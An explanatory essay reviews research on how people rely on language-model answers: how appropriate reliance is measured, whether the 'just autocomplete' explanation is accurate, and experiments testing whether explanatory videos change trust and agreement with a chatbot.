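# Do lay explanations of how language models work change how much people rely on them?

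## How is reliance on a language model measured, and when is it appropriate?

A language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it on a very large body of writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models, and people ask them about health, law, schoolwork, code and money. Many users act on the answers without checking them, while some discard answers that are right. Companies, teachers and journalists try to prevent both mistakes by telling users, for instance, that the model only predicts the next word or that it makes mistakes.

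Researchers who study how people use computers have run many experiments on whether such messages change what people do. Their choice of what to count matters because a message can reduce the number of wrong answers people accept and still leave them worse off.

### How a language model writes

At each step, the model takes in the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, with the opening words "So long and thanks for", where "all" gets a probability of .44, "the" .33, "your" .15 and "that" .08. The program then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random, with more probable tokens more likely to be drawn. If it picks "all", it adds "all" to the text, computes new probabilities for what follows "So long and thanks for all", picks again,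 and repeats until the text is complete.

The program answers questions in the same way. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of asking who wrote *The Origin of Species*, followed by a marker that an answer comes next. "Charles" should now have a high probability, and once the program has added it, "Darwin" should too. The program doesn't look up the answer during this loop, although some products add a search step around it. The model learned the link between Darwin and the book in training, by repeatedly predicting the next token across an enormous amount of text. Developers then train the model further on instructions paired with suitable responses, so that it continues a question with an answer rather than, say, another question.

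Because a language model usually picks its tokens at random, the same question can get different answers. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, three Microsoft researchers, note in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, their review of about 50 papers, that this variation confuses users and makes answers harder to check. A token probability is the probability the model gave a token just before writing it, and some experimental interfaces show them to users as coloured highlights. The probabilities measure how expected each word was at that point in the text, not how likely the sentence is to be true.

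### Four kinds of message

A system explanation is a plain account of how language models work in general. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a language model predicts the word most likely to come next, much as most people would finish "Mary had a little" with "lamb". Newspapers use shorter versions. The real-world descriptions in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) include a New York Times article that called language models "prediction machines".

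An answer explanation gives reasons for a particular answer, often with links to sources. A disclaimer is a general warning that the model may be wrong, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", and is worded the same for every answer. A confidence display is any signal of how sure the model is, such as a score of 70%, red shading over doubtful words, or a hedge like "I'm not sure, but".

Disclaimers and system explanations are the same whether an answer is right or wrong, so they cannot show which answers are wrong. They can make users more or less wary of all answers, but any more selective effect depends on how users apply them. For example, a user might learn from a system explanation to double-check exact quotations. Answer explanations and confidence displays vary with the answer, so they could in principle help people tell good answers from bad ones. This requires them to look different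 when the answer is wrong, but a fluent argument for a false claim may not look different from one for a true claim.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Reliance on a language model means acting on its answers, and researchers measure it by observing what people do. Trust is a user's attitude to the model, which researchers measure with questions such as "How far do you trust this system, from 1 to 7?" Trust and reliance often diverge. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. For example, someone with a deadline in ten minutes can paste a chatbot's paragraph despite distrusting it.

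A survey cannot replace a measure of behaviour. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice. Twenty collected ratings, such as trust, confidence or usefulness, and the reviewers conclude that these do not necessarily show whether people rely on the AI in the right cases. A user can rate a system highly because it tends to agree with them.

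Over-reliance means following the model when its answer is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues mention the lawyers who filed a court brief with six case citations that a language model had made up. Under-reliance means rejecting the model's answer when following it would have helped. Psychologists have long called a version of this "algorithm aversion", the tendency to ignore accurate recommendations because they come from a machine. Under-reliance gets less attention. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 report a measure of over-reliance and eight report a measure of under-reliance. Under-reliance can do as much harm as over-reliance, according to *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a paper on chatbots and information search.

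Appropriate reliance usually means following the model when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this definition "outcome-graded". In one of their examples, a person who gets 60% of some kind of question right is unsure and follows an AI that gets 99.999% right, but the AI is wrong this time. By the usual definition, the person relied on it inappropriately. In another example, two loan applications have identical details and identical AI advice, but one borrower defaults and the other repays. Under this definition, following the advice is appropriate in only one case, though nobody could have told the cases apart. Fok and Weld prefer a "strategy-graded" standard, under which people should follow the AI whenever they can expect it to do better than they would.

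Grading reliance by strategy is fairer to a person facing a single answer, but experimenters mostly grade by outcome because they know the right answers. Over many questions, they can count whether people follow right answers more often than wrong ones. Outcome grading fits some uses of a language model badly, however. Passi and colleagues observe that most research assumes that an answer is either fully right or fully wrong and that somebody knows which. A travel itinerary with one museum on the wrong side of the river is only partly wrong, and a sensible user would keep most of it.

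### Skepticism and verification

A count of accepted and rejected answers also leaves out what happens between reading an answer and acting on it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates three things that experimenters tend to treat as one. Skepticism is recognising that an answer may be inaccurate or may need checking. Verification is checking the answer against another source, and it has two layers, trying to check and catching the error. Reliance is whether the answer affects the decision. People can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or reject it without finding an error.

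A warning might therefore fail because users don't notice it, notice it but don't check the answer, check badly, or check well and follow the answer anyway. Researchers cannot tell these failures apart if they record only the user's final decision, and most record little else. Of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues classify in a table, all cover reliance, six cover verification and two cover skepticism. If a study records only final decisions and people accept fewer wrong answers after a warning, readers cannot tell whether people checked more or just rejected more answers.

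Some researchers record how people behave while using a model. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible errors in a chatbot's answers and had 77 participants use it to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing and copying. Participants who let more errors through tended to skip reading the task at the start, paste whole sections and return to the chatbot repeatedly. Some hesitated, asked a follow-up question and then accepted the false claim, which in Blanchard and colleagues' terms looks like skepticism followed by failed verification. Participants who caught more errors read the task closely and edited what they pasted. These are correlations, so they do not show that making people read the task first would help.

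### The two-stage test

Most experimenters measure reliance in two stages. A participant answers a question alone, then sees the model's answer and answers again. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis work this way. If a participant picks B, sees the model recommend D and switches to D, the advice probably changed her answer. If she had seen the question and the advice together, the experimenter couldn't tell whether she would have picked D anyway.

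Two-stage experiments probably show less over-reliance than everyday use would, because making people answer first also makes them think first, which is known to reduce over-reliance. Many ordinary users instead go straight to the chatbot.

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of participants' final answers that match the model's. It includes cases where the participant had the same answer from the start, and it ignores whether the model was right, so a high rate is good only if the model is accurate. The switch fraction avoids the first problem by looking only at cases where the participant's first answer differed from the model's, and measuring how often they changed to the model's answer. It still doesn't distinguish switches to correct answers from switches to incorrect ones.

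For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice, which *GPT has become financially literate* (2023), an early test of how people take financial advice from a language model, credits to Harvey and Fischer (1997):

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Weight of advice is how far a person moves from their first guess toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. If someone guesses that a jar holds 400 beans, the model's estimate is 600, and the person's final guess is 500, the weight of advice is 100/200, or 0.5. A person who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it entirely scores 1. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains that a final guess can be close to the advice only because the first guess already was, so weight of advice is a better measure than closeness alone.

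The formula can give extreme values when the first guess and the advice are close, because it divides by the difference between them. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) also notes this weakness. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) give the example of a hypothetical participant who guesses 600, sees advice of 544 and then answers 4,480, for a weight of advice of −69.3. They dropped values below −5 or above 5. Other researchers set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

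Researchers also have to choose what weight of advice counts as reliance, and this choice greatly affects the measured rate. In Bo and colleagues' bean-counting task, 79.7% of trials showed reliance when any movement towards the advice counted, 60.7% when people had to move more than half the distance, and 32.7% when they had to adopt the advice almost completely.

### Telling good advice from bad

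None of these numbers shows whether people followed the model in the right cases. Bo and colleagues assess this with a set of measures adapted from earlier work on AI advice by Max Schemmer and colleagues. They exclude trials in which the participant's first answer already matched the model's, because those involve no decision about whether to follow it. Each remaining trial has one of four outcomes.

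| | Participant follows the model | Participant does not |
|---|---|---|
| Following improves the answer | Positive LLM reliance (PL) | Negative self-reliance (NS), which is under-reliance |
| Following worsens the answer or fails to improve it | Negative LLM reliance (NL), which is over-reliance | Positive self-reliance (PS) |

Three figures come out of this table ("LLM" stands for large language model):

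- Relative LLM reliance, RLR = PL / (PL + NS), is the share of helpful advice that people follow.
- Relative self-reliance, RSR = PS / (PS + NL), is the share of harmful advice that people decline.
- The appropriate reliance ratio is RLR / (1 − RSR). Since 1 − RSR is the share of harmful advice that people follow, the ratio compares how often they follow good advice with how often they follow bad.

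A ratio of 1 means that people follow the model equally often whether it is right or wrong. A ratio above 1 means that they follow it more often when it is right. Bo and colleagues adapted these measures for an experiment with 400 participants, in which three interventions reduced over-reliance in some settings but mostly did not raise the ratio.

"Harmful" is slightly misleading here because it includes advice that merely fails to help. If a participant switches from wrong option B to wrong option D on the model's recommendation, that counts as over-reliance, although the final answer is no worse. The stated reason is that a person gains more by working at the problem than by swapping one error for another. Schemmer's version excludes such cases.

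The ratio can also look excellent when someone rejects most helpful advice. For example, someone who follows 10% of helpful advice and 5% of harmful advice has a ratio of 2. Studies need to report RLR and RSR alongside the ratio.

### What a warning does: a worked example

Suppose people follow 70% of a chatbot's helpful advice and 50% of its harmful advice. After the company adds a warning, they follow 56% of the helpful advice and 40% of the harmful advice.

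After the warning, over-reliance falls from 50% to 40%, and a researcher who measured nothing else would report a success. But people also follow less of the good advice, 56% instead of 70%. Both rates have fallen by a fifth, so the ratio between them is still 1.4. People have become warier but no better at telling good advice from bad.

Whether they end up with more right answers depends on the model. Assume that in every disagreement either the person or the model is right, and that a person who declines the advice keeps the first answer. Write p for the share of disagreements in which the model is right. Final accuracy in those disagreements is then

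p × RLR + (1 − p) × RSR

With RLR at 70% and RSR at 50% before the warning, and 56% and 60% after it, the results are as follows.

| Model right in | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of disagreements | 54% | 59.2% | +5.2 |
| about 42% | 58.3% | 58.3% | 0 |
| 50% | 60% | 58% | −2 |
| 90% | 68% | 56.4% | −11.6 |

In the last row, the model is right in 90 of every 100 disagreements. People used to follow it in 63 of those 90 and now follow it in 50.4, so they lose 12.6 right answers. In the ten where the model is wrong, they used to decline its answer five times and now decline it six times, so they gain one.

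The gain and the loss cancel when 0.14 × p = 0.10 × (1 − p), where p is the share of advice that is correct, so the break-even point is 10/24, or about 42%. Any message that cuts both rates of following by the same proportion, whether a fifth or a half, breaks even at 1 / (1 + ratio), where the ratio is the rate of following correct advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice. People who cannot tell good advice from bad have a ratio of 1, so their break-even point is 50%. The point is lower for people who are better at telling them apart, so blanket wariness begins to hurt them at a lower level of accuracy.

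The share p depends on the user as well as the model. Suppose a model gets 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions right and makes its mistakes independently of the person's. The model is right in about 86% of its disagreements with a novice who gets 60% right alone, and in about 32% of its disagreements with a specialist who gets 95% right alone. If both saw the warning in the example, a line of text under the chat box, it would lower the novice's accuracy in those disagreements by more than 10 points and raise the specialist's by about 2.

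*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. It compares this level with that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and always picks the side with the better expected result. A person over-relies by following the AI more often than the ideal and under-relies by following it less often. When the model is right in 90% of disagreements, the people in the example follow it in about two-thirds of them. Someone with no idea which answers were wrong could score 90% by following it every time. The people in the example therefore under-rely on the model, even though they accept half of its wrong answers, and the warning moves them further from the ideal. When the model is right in 20% of disagreements, the same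 people over-rely and the warning helps.

Guo and colleagues also split the lost score into two parts. One comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and the other, which they call discrimination loss, comes from following it in the wrong cases. A warning that makes people uniformly more cautious can reduce only the loss from following the AI too often, which may be zero when the model is strong.

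Two assumptions in the example favour leaving the warning out. The first is that all errors are equally bad, which is often untrue in medicine or law. If following a wrong answer did five times as much damage as missing a right one, the break-even point would rise from 42% to about 78%. The second is that people who decline the advice fall back on their own first answer. Outside the laboratory they could look the matter up, and a warning that sent them to a good source could raise accuracy even with an excellent model. Experiments often cannot show this because they forbid outside help, as Bo and colleagues did. Their study also showed good and bad advice equally often, which is a sound way to study how people react to each but does not show what effect a message would have when the model is nearly always right.

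Under those two conditions, an intervention that only lowers reliance does more harm as models improve. The invented warning lowers accuracy in disagreements by 2 points when the model is right in 50% of them, and by 13.8 points when it is right in 99%. To help users of a strong model, a message has to teach them to reject bad answers while still accepting almost all the good ones. When the model is right in 90% of disagreements, a one-point drop in how often people accept good advice cancels the benefit of a nine-point drop in how often they accept bad advice.

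## Is "it's just autocomplete" an accurate explanation?

### What people think a chatbot does

"It's just autocomplete" is probably the best-known system explanation, but most people think AI works some other way. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what an AI is doing when it responds to a prompt. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a blog post that reanalyses the published data, lists the four answer options and the share of respondents who chose each.

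| What the AI is doing | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| "looking up the exact answer in a database" | 45% |
| "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned" | 28% |
| following "a script of prewritten responses" | 21% |
| passing on answers that a human writes in the background | 6% |

Blind guessing would put 25% on each option, so the 28% may well include many people who didn't know. Regular chatbot users did no better than everyone else, with 27% choosing next-word guessing and 44% choosing the database. The question is a little unfair to them, because respondents had to pick one option and many chatbots now search the web before they reply. Even then, the chatbot writes new text about the pages it found rather than fetching an exact answer.

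The post suggests that the database belief leads people to trust answers too much. That is plausible, since people tend to assume that somebody checked a database's contents, but the poll did not measure reliance. Other surveys mostly test vocabulary. For example, YouGov found in April 2026 that 34% of Americans knew what "LLM" stands for, but knowing this would not help them judge an answer.

Researchers have also looked for mistaken beliefs in what users type. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) reports signs of such beliefs in 450 of 754 programming chats. An automated filter had already picked out chats suspected of containing them, so this proportion doesn't apply to programmers in general.

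### What the phrase gets right

"Autocomplete" corrects the idea that a language model looks up its answers in a database. *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), a jigsaw puzzle with teaching cards, includes a card headed "ChatGPT is not a database", which explains that the model keeps no copy of its training texts as such and so has no stored answer to find. The model produces true and false sentences by the same procedure, and both can read well because it learned from a vast amount of competent prose. Fluent wording is therefore no evidence that a claim is true.

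Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, points out that one of the lawyers who filed a brief with six invented citations did try to check. He asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that it was and that he could find it in legal databases such as Westlaw. ChatGPT produced this second answer by next-token prediction too, with no record of where the first had come from, so asking again was not the reasonable check it would have been with a database. A lawyer who took the autocomplete explanation seriously would have looked for the case in Westlaw himself.

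### Training after next-word prediction

The comparison with a phone keyboard works best for a model that has finished only the first stage of training. Such a model, which hardly anyone chats with, continues a text roughly as the writing it learned from would.

Once the model has learned to follow instructions, developers usually train it on human feedback too. In a common version, people compare pairs of answers and say which is better, a second program learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the model to produce answers that the second program scores highly. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that this training changes the model's weights, the same numbers that hold its knowledge and skills, so it isn't a filter on top of an unchanged autocomplete. Afterwards the model still gives every token a probability, but the probabilities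 now favour the sort of answer that people rated well, which may differ from the most common continuation on the internet. People can rate a wrong answer highly if they don't notice the mistake.

Developers also train many recent models on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems with known solutions or programming tasks with automatic tests. The model writes many attempts, a program marks them, and training makes the token choices in the successful attempts more likely. Because this training rewards correct results, it would be wrong to say that the model has only learned what a solution looks like. However, the method requires a program that can mark thousands of attempts, which is possible for a proof or a piece of code but not for advice on whether to leave a job. A model that is excellent at algebra may therefore not be equally good at advice.

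### Search and other tools

A chatbot is also more than its model. In many products, software around the model runs commands that the model writes, such as a web search or a calculation, and adds the results to the text that the model continues. The model still predicts the next token at each step, but the answer can now depend on information that wasn't in its training data.

Lin reports that GeneGPT, a system that let a language model query the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Lin also reports that giving GPT-4 retrieved text improved its factual accuracy on FreshQA, another question set, by 32.6% to 49%.

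Memory works in a similar way. By itself, a model has only its weights and the text it is given. In an experiment in *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), one participant tested this by typing "What is my mother's name again? I told you yesterday". A model by itself has no way to retrieve the name, but some products store earlier chats and add parts of them to the text, so they might answer correctly. Someone who has learned only that a chatbot is autocomplete would wrongly expect all of them to fail.

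### Does the mechanism settle what a model can do?

Most of the disagreement is over the word "just". *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) popularised the deflationary view, describing a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words according to how words tend to combine, without reference to meaning. On this view, readers find coherence in the result because they are used to text that a person meant. As Lin notes, this was one part of a wider argument about the size of models, the origin of their data and the harm that human-like text can do. People later treated the slogan as a general theory of what models are.

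Shanahan makes a more limited argument about language in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). When someone asks a model who first walked on the Moon and it replies "Neil Armstrong", he suggests that the real question was which words were likely to come next, given the text the model learned from. He warns against casually saying that a bare model "knows" or "believes" things, because people will then expect it to behave like a person who does. He treats systems that can also take in evidence from the world as a harder case.

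Other people draw a much stronger conclusion. Morning Consult's *Mistrust and Misunderstanding* (2023) quotes an interviewee who said that AI can't reason about the world and then called it a word prediction algorithm. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Millière and Buckner call the step from describing a mechanism to denying a capability the redescription fallacy. Describing a piano as hammers hitting strings doesn't show that it can't produce harmony, and describing a brain as neurons firing doesn't show that it can't think. To rule out a capability, a critic has to show that a system of that kind could not have it.

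Millière and Buckner seem clearly right on this point. Predicting the next word of a detective novel well may require working out who did it, so the training objective sets no obvious limit on what a model has to learn. Testing is still needed to show that a particular model has a particular ability. Much of Shanahan's advice also still holds, because a model can be very capable and still be nothing like the human expert whose manner it has learned. Lin similarly holds that current models have a working understanding of many tasks, but that this is no evidence of human-like experience, intentions or beliefs.

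### Evidence that models plan ahead

One version of the autocomplete claim can be tested. If a model only ever works out the next word, nothing inside it should represent a word it will write several steps later.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, where they worked. They looked for features, patterns of internal activity that tend to go with one concept, and traced how these influence each other. They then gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it write a second line that rhymed. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. That line normally ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it ended in "habit" instead, as *Detecting and Characterizing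 Planning in Language Models* (2025) recounts. So the features affected what the model wrote.

The same researchers found intermediate steps inside a single prediction. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model activated features for Texas before producing "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model wrote "Sacramento". These examples are selected successes, though. The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found planned words in only about half of the poems.

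Results from other models are mixed. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the model with 14 billion parameters correctly wrote "an" more than 80% of the time. Suppressing features for the coming noun made the models worse at choosing "an", and amplifying those features made them better. In rhyming couplets, however, even the large models did not shape the line to suit the rhyme.

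*Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports signs of a planned rhyme at the line break only in the largest models of the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports planning in 23 models, some with as few as one billion parameters. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found that the models it tested, which were far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the rhyme only when they reached it. Some of the disagreement may come from different standards of proof. Hanna and Ameisen point out that researchers can sometimes read a future word off a model's internal state even if the model doesn't use it, so they count it as planning only if changing the state changes the text.

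Together, the experiments show that "it only thinks one word ahead" is a poor description of at least some models, probably especially the larger ones. They have little bearing on whether a model's output is true, because a model could carefully plan a sentence around a case citation that doesn't exist.

### The phrase as a guide for users

People use an explanation to decide what to expect. Someone who takes "just autocomplete" literally would expect good small talk and bad reasoning. Yet in 2026 AI systems proved major open conjectures in mathematics. Lin describes some of the groundwork, including AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model proposes solutions and a program scores them. It was applied to 67 mathematical problems, matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on several. AlphaEvolve's success may owe much to the scoring program, but "autocomplete" still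 wouldn't lead a user to expect any of these results.

Expecting too little of a model can also be harmful. Lin cites a 2024 trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors using conventional resources. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher than the conventional group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trial did not test what the doctors believed about the model, so under-reliance is only one possible reason for the small gain. Still, a phrase that encourages people to dismiss a model would probably not have helped them.

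Like any system explanation, the phrase also can't show which answers are wrong. Even people who study the process in some detail can miss the practical lesson that a confident answer may be incorrect. Lincroft and colleagues had 61 non-experts spend about an hour with one of two interactive tools that show how a model produces text. On multiple-choice questions afterwards, one group got 57% right and the other 67%, where guessing would score 25%. The lower-scoring group did about as well as the other on next-token prediction, but its weakest topics included how a confident model differs from a correct one and how producing an answer differs from retrieving it. Participants weren't tested beforehand, so we can't tell how much either group learned.

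Sarkar argues that users mostly need help deciding whether an answer is correct, how to fix it if it isn't, and whether to trust it. If a chatbot writes a spreadsheet formula, an explanation of what the formula does is far more useful than an explanation of the network that wrote it.

Someone who asks a chatbot for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller would benefit from knowing whether the number came from the model's weights or from a page the software had just fetched, and which page. It would also help to know whether anything other than the model had checked the number, and how often the model gets dosage questions right compared with the person's own guess. Most of all, the person needs a quick way to check the answer, which might be the leaflet in the box. The card in *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* warns that what the model generates may not match what the search finds, so a link alone isn't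 enough.

No fixed sentence about how language models work can supply these details. A sentence could describe how reliable models are on a type of question, but it would need regular updating. In 2023 it was sensible to tell people not to trust a chatbot's arithmetic, but anyone who still follows that advice will reject many correct answers.

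## Does learning how language models work change how people use their answers?

An incomplete explanation can still be worth giving if it leads people to use a model's answers more carefully. Researchers can test this by explaining language models to some people and not to others, then comparing what the two groups do with the same answers, but few have done so. The most direct test is a pair of experiments in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, by Allison Chen, Amaya Dharmasiri and colleagues at Princeton, Stanford and Rutgers.

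### A five-minute explanation

Chen and colleagues made three videos, each under five minutes. The "machine" video is a careful version of the autocomplete explanation. Its narrator explains that the model predicts a word, adds it to the text and repeats, using a mechanism called attention to pick up clues from the text so far. In "My favorite summer activity is going to the...", the word "favorite" suggests something pleasant, "to" suggests a place, and "summer" narrows down which places are likely. The model might then pick "beach", "waterpark" or "mountains". The narrator calls this choice among probable words sampling, and says it is why replies to the same prompt vary. The training text is hundreds of gigabytes, which would take a person thousands of years to read.

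That explanation is much fuller than a newspaper phrase, although it covers only the first stage of training and leaves out search and other tools. The narrator also never mentions that a model can give a false answer or suggests checking one, which probably matters more for reliance. The video ends by saying that people should know how models work so that they can use them "more safely and effectively", but it leaves viewers to work out what to do differently. Some viewers presumably never get from "it picks a probable word" to "the date in this answer may be wrong".

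The "tool" video lists tasks that language models can do and gives tips, such as writing specific prompts and asking again if the first reply disappoints. The "companion" video compares talking to a model with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you" and ends by calling models "social and intelligent beings". A fourth group in Chen and colleagues' experiments watched no video. The machine video teaches how models work, while the tool video teaches how to use them. *From Use to Oversight* (2026), a paper on AI writing assistants, calls a person's idea of how a system works a structural mental model, and an idea of how to use it a functional one.

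### Effects on beliefs and attitudes

For the first experiment in November 2024, Chen and colleagues recruited 470 American adults who had no programming experience and said they knew little about AI. Each person was randomly assigned to watch one of the videos or none, and then rated from 1 to 7 how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired.

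People who watched the machine video, which explained next-word prediction, did not rate models as less like minds than people who saw no video did. Only the companion video changed these beliefs, with an average rating of 2.76 against 2.40 in the other three groups. Across all groups, ratings for emotions (1.75 on average) and bodily feelings (1.12) were already so low that the machine video could hardly have reduced them. But ratings for cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and knowing things, averaged 4.60 and could have fallen much further. Viewers may have been right to keep their opinion of a model's reasoning after hearing about next-word prediction, since knowing the mechanism isn't enough to tell what a model can do.

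People who watched the machine video agreed more strongly that they could get a language model to do what they wanted (5.15 on a seven-point scale) than people who saw no video (4.70). They also felt more positive about language models overall (4.98 compared with 4.48). The tool video raised this confidence in getting a model to do what they wanted even more, to 5.39. On trust in a model's results, the only reliable difference was between the tool group (4.77) and the companion group (4.31), with the machine group in between. The companion video made models seem more like minds without making their output seem more trustworthy.

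A teacher who showed the machine video to make a class more careful might call this a mild backfire, because the class would come away half a point more confident and half a point fonder of language models, with the same beliefs about what the models can do. People who watched any of the videos were also more confident in their own ratings of the 40 capacities than people who watched none (4.95 against 4.47), though their ratings were no different on average.

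But confidence in steering a model is different from trust in its answers, and that confidence may be justified. Someone who has learned that replies vary has a reason to ask again when the first one is poor. The warmer feelings may come partly from the script's tone, since it opens with the "tremendous increase in popularity" of language models and closes by saying that they are transforming society. The script would have backfired if these changes led people to accept more wrong answers, but ratings don't measure that.

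### Effects on reliance

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment that did measure behaviour. They recruited 604 new participants, who used chatbots no more than once or twice a week, and randomly gave them the same videos or none. Each participant then answered eight two-option factual questions, such as whether more people have been to the surface of the Moon or to the bottom of the Mariana Trench (the answer is the trench). Under each question was a reply of about 100 words, attributed to a fictitious language model called "Theta". GPT-4o had written all the replies in advance. The questions and many of the replies came from a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues.

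Theta was right on four of the eight questions and wrong on the other four. Two of the right replies and two of the wrong ones contradicted themselves, and the rest were coherent. For example, one reply about the sunken city of Port Royal in Jamaica began by saying people can scuba dive there, then said the government had completely banned it, and then recommended licensed tours. The researchers had asked GPT-4o for contradictions that a careful reader would catch and a skimmer would miss.

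They measured reliance by the agreement rate.

| Video | Agreement with Theta |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |
| Companion | 76.6% |

The differences between groups are not statistically significant (p = 0.487), but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small effect. The 95% confidence intervals for agreement are 69.6% to 79.9% in the machine group and 71.5% to 80.5% in the no-video group, so the machine video could have lowered or raised agreement by a few points. A large drop is very unlikely. Participants also didn't answer alone first, so the agreement rates include answers they would have given anyway. A video about language models cannot change those answers, which made an effect harder to find.

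### Did the machine video make people more vigilant?

One result did depend on the video. Every group followed the self-contradictory replies less often than the coherent ones, but the difference was larger among people who had seen the machine video.

| | Agreement with coherent replies | Agreement with self-contradictory replies |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 85.2% | 62.3% |
| Machine video | 87.3% | 57.1% |
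| Other three groups, calculated from the rows above | about 84% | about 64% |

(These percentages come from a statistical model that averages on a log-odds scale, which is why 87.3% and 57.1% don't average out to 75.1%.)

The gap is about 30 points in the machine group and about 20 points in the others, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.004). Chen and colleagues suggest that presenting language models as machines may make people more skeptical when answers are unreliable. The video may well have made people react more strongly to contradictions, possibly because of its passage on sampling. Chat interfaces usually show one reply to each prompt, as *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) points out, so most users don't see how much replies vary. Someone who has just learned that a model picks its words partly at random can explain why a reply contradicts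 itself, and perhaps has a reason to discount it.

It is much less clear that this vigilance helped anyone. In this experiment, a contradiction did not signal a wrong answer, because half of the self-contradictory replies reached the right one. On a question with two options, rejecting a right reply means giving a wrong answer. If the machine group became warier of right and wrong contradictory replies by the same amount, the gains and losses would cancel out.

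Chen and colleagues report accuracy for all participants together in their appendix, but not separately for each video. People answered 45.1% of questions correctly when Theta's reply was coherent and 44.9% when it contradicted itself, a difference well within chance (p = 0.904). Accuracy didn't improve even though contradictions lowered agreement by 23 points. The extra drop in agreement of about seven points in the machine group probably didn't raise accuracy either.

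The machine group also agreed slightly more often than the others with coherent replies, half of which were wrong. The difference was three points, which is small enough to be chance, but nothing suggests that the machine video helped people with fluent false answers, where they most need help. One such answer stated that food takes about 30 seconds to reach the stomach (the right answer was seven), and supported this with the length of the oesophagus and a description of its muscle contractions.

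Reacting to contradictions would be more useful outside the experiment, where people can look things up. At least one of two contradictory statements must be false, so a contradiction is a good reason to check. Participants seemed to notice the contradictions. They spent about 77 seconds on questions with self-contradictory replies, compared with 57 seconds on the others, and wrote down a follow-up question 43% of the time, compared with 22%. But they couldn't get an answer because Theta's replies were fixed. In Blanchard and colleagues' terms, the contradictions produced skepticism and something like an attempt at verification. Letting participants ask Theta again or search the web would be a fairer test of the machine video.

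### Questions on which doubt falls on the right answers

Participants answered 67.2% of questions correctly when Theta was right and 24.6% when it was wrong. Overall they scored about 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. This is mostly because many of the questions have surprising answers, so people's own guesses tended to be wrong and to match Theta's errors. Participants agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong (79.7%) than when it was right (70.7%), though this difference falls just short of statistical significance.

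Their other behaviour also shows that they tended to doubt Theta's right answers. When Theta was right, people were less confident in their answers, took about eight seconds longer and wrote follow-up questions more often (34% of the time, compared with 29%) than when it was wrong. These questions can show whether a video makes people follow a model less, but they are badly suited to showing whether it makes people better at telling good answers from bad, since neither the reply nor their own knowledge helped them much in judging the answer.

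The error rate is also unrealistic. Only two of the eight replies were both right and coherent. Chen and colleagues chose this balance to compare the four kinds of reply fairly, and they acknowledge that people meet fewer unreliable answers in real life. The error rate affects whether relying less on the model would help users. If a stronger video had cut agreement by a fifth, for right and wrong replies alike, accuracy would have risen by about one percentage point, based on the agreement rates in the experiment. If Theta had been right nine times out of ten, the same cut would have lowered accuracy by about 11 points. The videos' failure to reduce reliance could therefore be good for users of a strong model.

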